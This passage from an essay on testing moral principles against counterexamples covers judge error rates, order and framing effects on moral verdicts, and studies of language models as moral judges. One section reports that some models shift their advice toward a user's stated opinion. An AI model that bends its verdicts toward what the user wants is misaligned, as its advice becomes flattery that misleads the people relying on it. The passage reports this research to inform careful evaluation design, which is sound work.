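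These candidates tend to make different mistakes, so pooling their verdicts and reporting only the majority's loses information. If most wives had accepted a case against Hale's rule and most judges had dismissed it, a combined vote could have hidden their disagreement, the one result worth investigating.

### How judges' errors change the calculation

A search succeeds only if the searcher proposes a real counterexample and the judges accept it, and the detection rate d covers both steps. Let d now be only the probability that the searcher proposes a real counterexample, and let a be the probability that the judges accept it. Suppose d is 0.3 and a is 0.8.

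1. A search now refutes a false principle with probability d × a, which is 0.24.
2. If the searches and the judges' errors are independent, the principle survives ten searches with probability 0.76^10, or about 0.064.
3. The Bayes factor for survival is 1/0.064, or about 16, compared with 35 for judges who never miss a real counterexample. If a is 0.5, it is about 5.

More searching can make up for judges who miss cases at random. With a at 0.5, reaching a factor of 35 takes 22 searches instead of ten. But if the judges never accept a certain kind of case, false principles whose only counterexamples are of that kind survive every search. These principles add to the shared blind spot b and so lower the ceiling on the factor.

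An average acceptance rate can hide this difference. Suppose the judges accept every real counterexample to half of all false principles and none to the other half. Then the average value of a is 0.5, but ten failed searches give a factor of about 2 instead of 5.

Judges can also accept cases they should dismiss. Suppose each search gives them one bad case, along with any real one, and they accept 2% of bad cases.

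1. A true principle survives ten searches with probability 0.98^10, or about 0.82, so it fails 18% of the time.
2. A false principle has to survive the bad cases as well as the real ones, so it survives with probability 0.98^10 × 0.76^10.
3. The Bayes factor is the first number divided by the second. 0.98^10 cancels, and the factor is still about 16.

Wrong acceptances therefore lead us to reject true principles without making the survivors less credible. This assumes that wrong acceptances are independent of the judges' other errors and equally common for true and false principles, and that d counts only real counterexamples. If d instead counts every refutation of a false principle, including those by bad cases, the factor falls, as it did from 35 to 12 when each search had a one in ten chance of wrongly refuting a true principle.

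The chance that judges' errors will wrongly reject a true principle grows quickly with the size of the search. If the judges wrongly accept 2% of bad cases, a true principle would survive a thousand of them about twice in a billion tries. For an even chance of survival, the judges could make only about one mistake in 1,400 cases. So if a principle survives thousands of cases proposed by a language model, the judges were either extraordinarily accurate or inclined to side with the principle. Requiring a second, independent panel to confirm each counterexample would cut the error rate from 2% to 0.04%, and a true principle would then survive the thousand cases about two times in three. But the panels would also confirm fewer real counterexamples, with a falling from 0.8 to 0.64, and the factor for ten searches would drop from 16 to about 8.

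The same numbers help to decide between Mizrahi's two possibilities when the judges accept a case. A search ends in an accepted counterexample 2% of the time if the principle is true and about 26% of the time if it is false, so one acceptance divides the odds in the principle's favour by about 13. A principle with a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.41, and it is still quite possible that the judges are wrong. A second acceptance lowers the probability to about 0.05, provided that a mistake about the first case does not make a mistake about the second more likely, as it would with two stories about unimaginably large populations.

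## Evidence on whose moral verdicts are reliable

The calculation for fallible judges used made-up rates for how often they accept real and bad counterexamples. Researchers have run many experiments on moral judges, but hardly any measure rates like these, because that would require knowing which counterexamples are real. We want to know judges' accuracy, which is how often their verdicts are correct, but most experiments measure agreement or stability instead. Agreement is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same case. Stability is how often one judge gives the same verdict after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a change of wording.

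Agreement and stability can be measured by comparing verdicts with one another, but measuring accuracy requires knowing the correct answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters of them compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid volunteers or experts. The resulting scores measure agreement with the people who supplied the standard, though they can be mistaken for accuracy. Only 41% of the papers tested whether a model was consistent, and 15% assessed whether its verdict was one that a reasonable person could hold.

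Low scores for agreement and stability prove more than high ones. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, at least one is wrong, so a pair who agree on 78% of cases can't be right more than 89% of the time on average. The two judges in the Counterexample Game who agreed on only 57% can't have averaged more than 78.5%. But two judges who always agree could both be wrong every time. Hale never wavered on a husband's immunity from prosecution for raping his wife, and most English judges agreed with him for generations.

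### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups moral cases in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the comparison groups'. The philosophers were also more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect after one order (62%) than after the other (46%).

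The philosophers may have answered too quickly or not been specialists, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, designed a second study to test this objection. They emailed academics at American universities, and 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects took part. Each participant rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. One case was always Switch. The other was either Push, in which the agent shoves a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar, or Drop, in which he pulls a lever that drops someone in front of it. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and were told to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case.

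People who saw Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, and people who saw it second gave it 4.2. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. The two averages fall on opposite sides of the neutral point, so turning the trolley seemed slightly good or slightly bad depending on when people saw the case. Order had less effect on Drop (0.31 standard deviations) and Push (0.18).

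Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that reduced the effect of the order in which cases were presented. Their study was large enough to detect even a small difference in this effect between philosophers and other academics, but they found none. Telling participants to reflect raised the typical time spent on the first case from 49 to 98 seconds but did not reduce the effect. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases as equally bad when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That shift was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

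Philosophers' published views of the trolley problem rest on more than ninety-eight seconds of reflection. However, the order affected the 40% who reported already having a stable opinion about the problem no less than it affected the others. A fairer objection is that the effect on principles did not recur in 2015, when philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at nearly the same rate after either order (59% and 62%). The evidence that order changes their principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

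### The wording of the cases

The same participants also faced a problem made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many would die, and 32% did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

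Because the wording was assigned at random, at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other one. If the gamble is the right programme, the philosophers were right 79% of the time with one wording and 32% with the other, which averages 55.5%. If the safe programme is right, they averaged 44.5%. Whichever is right, they did little better than chance at best. But perhaps neither programme is wrong, since both save 200 people on average, and then it was not a mistake to let the wording break the tie. This defence is weaker for the shift in Switch.

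McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive or negative wording affects moral judgments. The average effect was half a standard deviation. They found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print studies that find an effect, so the true effect may be smaller.

### Are philosophers better judges at all?

Philosophers who dismiss experiments on the public's intuitions often say that trained people are less easily misled. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence claims both that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they are better. To be better, philosophers' verdicts would have to depend less on factors irrelevant to the truth.

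Later evidence is slightly more favorable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021) describes a large online experiment in which moral philosophers and laypeople each judged five scenarios, written to exploit five known biases. In one, Carl can save five swimmers by making a noise that diverts a shark towards himself, but the shark will then kill a fisherman who is in the way. Some participants read that the noise would result in the five being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed.

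Across the five scenarios, wording affected the verdicts of both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was larger for laypeople, but the difference could be due to chance. By a strict statistical test, wording affected philosophers only in a version of the disease problem, while it also affected laypeople in the shark case. By a looser test, it affected philosophers in three scenarios and laypeople in four. When Schwitzgebel asked in the comments whether the result allowed for the number of effects tested, Wiegmann conceded that the shark finding would no longer be significant after such a correction, but said he would still bet on it holding up.

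Horvath and Wiegmann note that nobody can predict, without testing, which biases philosophers will resist. In an earlier study, *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, adding irrelevant alternatives to the push case made pushing seem more acceptable, and expert moral philosophers were no less susceptible than laypeople. So philosophers may have a small advantage in some cases, but not one large enough to let them overrule everyone else's verdicts.

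### The public in different countries

Most of these experiments used people from a few rich countries. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, asked participants about Switch, Loop and the footbridge case. Overall, 81% accepted killing the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country, but the percentages varied a lot. The participants were volunteers who had found the study's website, so they may not represent their countries well.

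Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, argues that results like these have received too little emphasis and that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups and situations. Edouard Machery, by contrast, argued in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that judgments about philosophical cases vary so much with culture and presentation that philosophers should mostly stop relying on them. He and Stephen Stich have also replied to Knobe that his account of the research is misleading. According to a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing effects are real, but many researchers once saw them as part of a larger pattern in which trivial things like a room's decor could change people's judgments, and that broader view needs revisiting.

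Part of the dispute comes from asking two different things of a judge. Judges are fairly steady when they compare cases, and much less steady when they say whether a single act is wrong. Every country in Awad and colleagues' study put the three cases in the same order, while the share who accepted pushing varied. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants behaved in the same way. Only 2% rated Switch as worse than Push or Drop, but the order decided how many saw any difference:

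| Share who rated the second act worse than Switch | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 76% | 55% |
| Drop | 54% | 30% |

(The figures leave out the 2%.)

The principle that only the number of deaths matters implies that Push and Switch are equally bad. Most participants disagreed whichever case they saw first, so this counterexample does not depend on the order. If Drop replaces Push, the counterexample succeeds in one order and fails in the other. Switch refutes the rule that killing one to save five is always wrong only if judges say outright that turning the trolley is permissible, which is the less steady sort of verdict.

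The public's verdicts on comparisons in population ethics are still not settled. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People preferred populations with more total welfare and also populations with higher average welfare, and these preferences conflict in Parfit's case. Their preference for a higher average even led them to think it better to add suffering people to a world that was already more miserable, because the newcomers raised the average. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the larger total grew stronger. This moved them towards total utilitarianism, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but it doesn't show that the public would accept that conclusion. Anyone who takes the public's reflective verdicts as the standard should be wary of citing its first reactions against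 total utilitarianism.

### Language models as judges

Anyone who searches thousands of cases may want a language model to judge them, so the models' biases matter. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set a rule against the greater good, the models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. In a further experiment, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the question was reversed. The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

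A panel of models biased against action would judge it wrong to pull the lever in Switch. It would therefore mistakenly dismiss the case, and the rule that Switch counts against would survive. The panel would also too readily accept counterexamples to any principle that requires people to intervene.

Cheung and colleagues tested models from 2024. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested four newer models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. Each conversation gave one reason for an act and one against it. The researchers changed the order of the reasons, put them in one message or spread them over two, and in some versions had the user say what he thought he should do. Another model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't)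 to 1 (definitely do). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters on 86% of a sample, while the two humans matched each other on 94%.

Remarks about the weather and typing in capital letters did not change the models' advice, while relevant new facts from the user usually did. But reversing the order of the two reasons reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the reasons over two messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%. Models tended to follow whichever reason came last. If the dilemmas have right answers, one of the two answers in each reversal must be wrong, so a model that reverses itself in 22% of cases gets at least 11% of its answers wrong. Tennant and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, and some of the dilemmas may have no single right answer.

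Stating the user's opinion moved the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro towards it by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average, though in single cases the shift reached 75%. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. A judge biased towards the user's opinion is especially risky when the person running the search hopes the principle will survive, and a prompt such as "I think my principle handles this case" might be enough to change the judge's verdict.

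A searcher can easily reduce some of these problems by presenting each case complete and without comment. When the models saw both reasons in one message, the order of the reasons made little difference on average.

### Scoring the reasons

A judge can reach the right verdict for bad reasons, so some researchers also score the reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared written answers on five skills: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching a clear conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. Members of the public (590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second) read pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them and picked the better one on each skill.

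The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. Six models, all now superseded, did as well as laypeople or better on every skill. GPT-4o did best, and raters preferred its list of relevant features to a layperson's about 58% of the time. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases with the relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones. Three models did significantly worse than laypeople at spotting what mattered, and raters preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list only about 41% of the time. Published cases have usually had the irrelevant details removed, so much of the work of identifying what matters is already done.

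Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and raters did not prefer their answers to the laypeople's on any of the five skills. This is weaker evidence against expertise than it sounds, because the researchers used answers from only nine philosophers and compared the best answer in each group, not a typical one. The raters were also laypeople, so their scores measure how convincing an answer is to the public, and they may not value what philosophers are good at. On average, only about 73% of them agreed on which answer was better.

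Stated reasons may not show what produced a verdict, either. Samway and colleagues found that language models mostly appealed to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing whom a self-driving car should save, but appealed more to good results when they chose first and explained afterwards. A panel that records a model's reasons should therefore ask for them before the verdict and treat them as clues to check.

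### What agreement between unlike judges adds

Suppose two judges are each right about 80% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. So they agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). If instead they always make the same mistakes, they agree about everything and are right 80% of the time. The second pair's agreement adds nothing to either judge's verdict alone, even though the pair looks more reliable because it agrees more often.

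This is why the 91% agreement that Machidon and colleagues measured between pairs of leading models is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Low agreement isn't good in itself either, since two people who decide by tossing coins are independent but unreliable.

Judges from different backgrounds may still make the same mistakes. In the disease problem, about four in five philosophers and four in five other academics chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but most people in both groups chose the safe programme when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. Anyone who saw only the first result might take it for a strong consensus between experts and non-experts. Changing the wording revealed the problem, which adding people from other professions would not have done.

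Agreement between judges is most informative when they are likely to err in opposite directions. If lenders and borrowers both say that it is wrong to profit from a neighbour in distress, self-interest can't explain the lenders' verdict. If total utilitarians and their critics agree that some theory of population gives the wrong answer, loyalty to a theory can't explain both verdicts. Language models are a poor source of opposing errors because they learned from what people wrote. Cheung and colleagues found that models have a stronger form of the human bias toward inaction, so when a model and people both favour inaction, the model may only be repeating that bias.

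### A panel for deciding on counterexamples

None of this evidence shows which group is most accurate, but it favours a mixed panel of people over philosophers alone, and either of them over language models alone. The instability of verdicts also suggests that the way the panel sees the cases matters nearly as much as who sits on it. A reasonable procedure would be this:

1. Two or three philosophers who have not seen the verdicts check what the principle implies about the case and whether the case falls within its scope.
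2. Two groups whose mistakes are likely to differ judge the act itself, each person alone. One group should include people whom the principle affects.
3. Half of each group read one wording and half another. The wordings should reverse the question as well, so that some people say whether the act is wrong and others whether it is permissible. Everybody sees the new case before any related one.
4. Each judge also gets a few cases whose verdicts neither the principle's defenders nor its critics dispute. This is the only check on accuracy available, and because such cases are easy it will make the judges look better than they are.

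Two groups and two wordings give four sets of answers to each case. Fifty people in each set would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but would require 200 people per case, which is too many for a search that produces thousands of cases. A language model can do the first sorting if people check a random sample of the cases it discards. If they examine 300 of 10,000 discarded cases and accept none, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about 100 good counterexamples among the rest, so a large search may need a larger sample.

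The panel should report the share of judges who accepted each serious case, separately for each group and wording. It should then classify the case as accepted if clear majorities in all four sets accept it, dismissed if clear majorities in all four reject it, and disputed otherwise. Under this rule, fewer of the famous counterexamples would count than philosophers are used to. Switch and the Repugnant Conclusion might well be classed as disputed.

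When judges can't settle a case, they may be confused or the case may have no single right answer, and a panel can't always tell which. A report of the search should still give the number of disputed counterexamples alongside the number accepted. A principle with no accepted counterexamples and forty disputed ones has fared worse than a principle with none of either. If a different panel might have accepted one of the forty, the first principle's survival depends partly on who the judges were.
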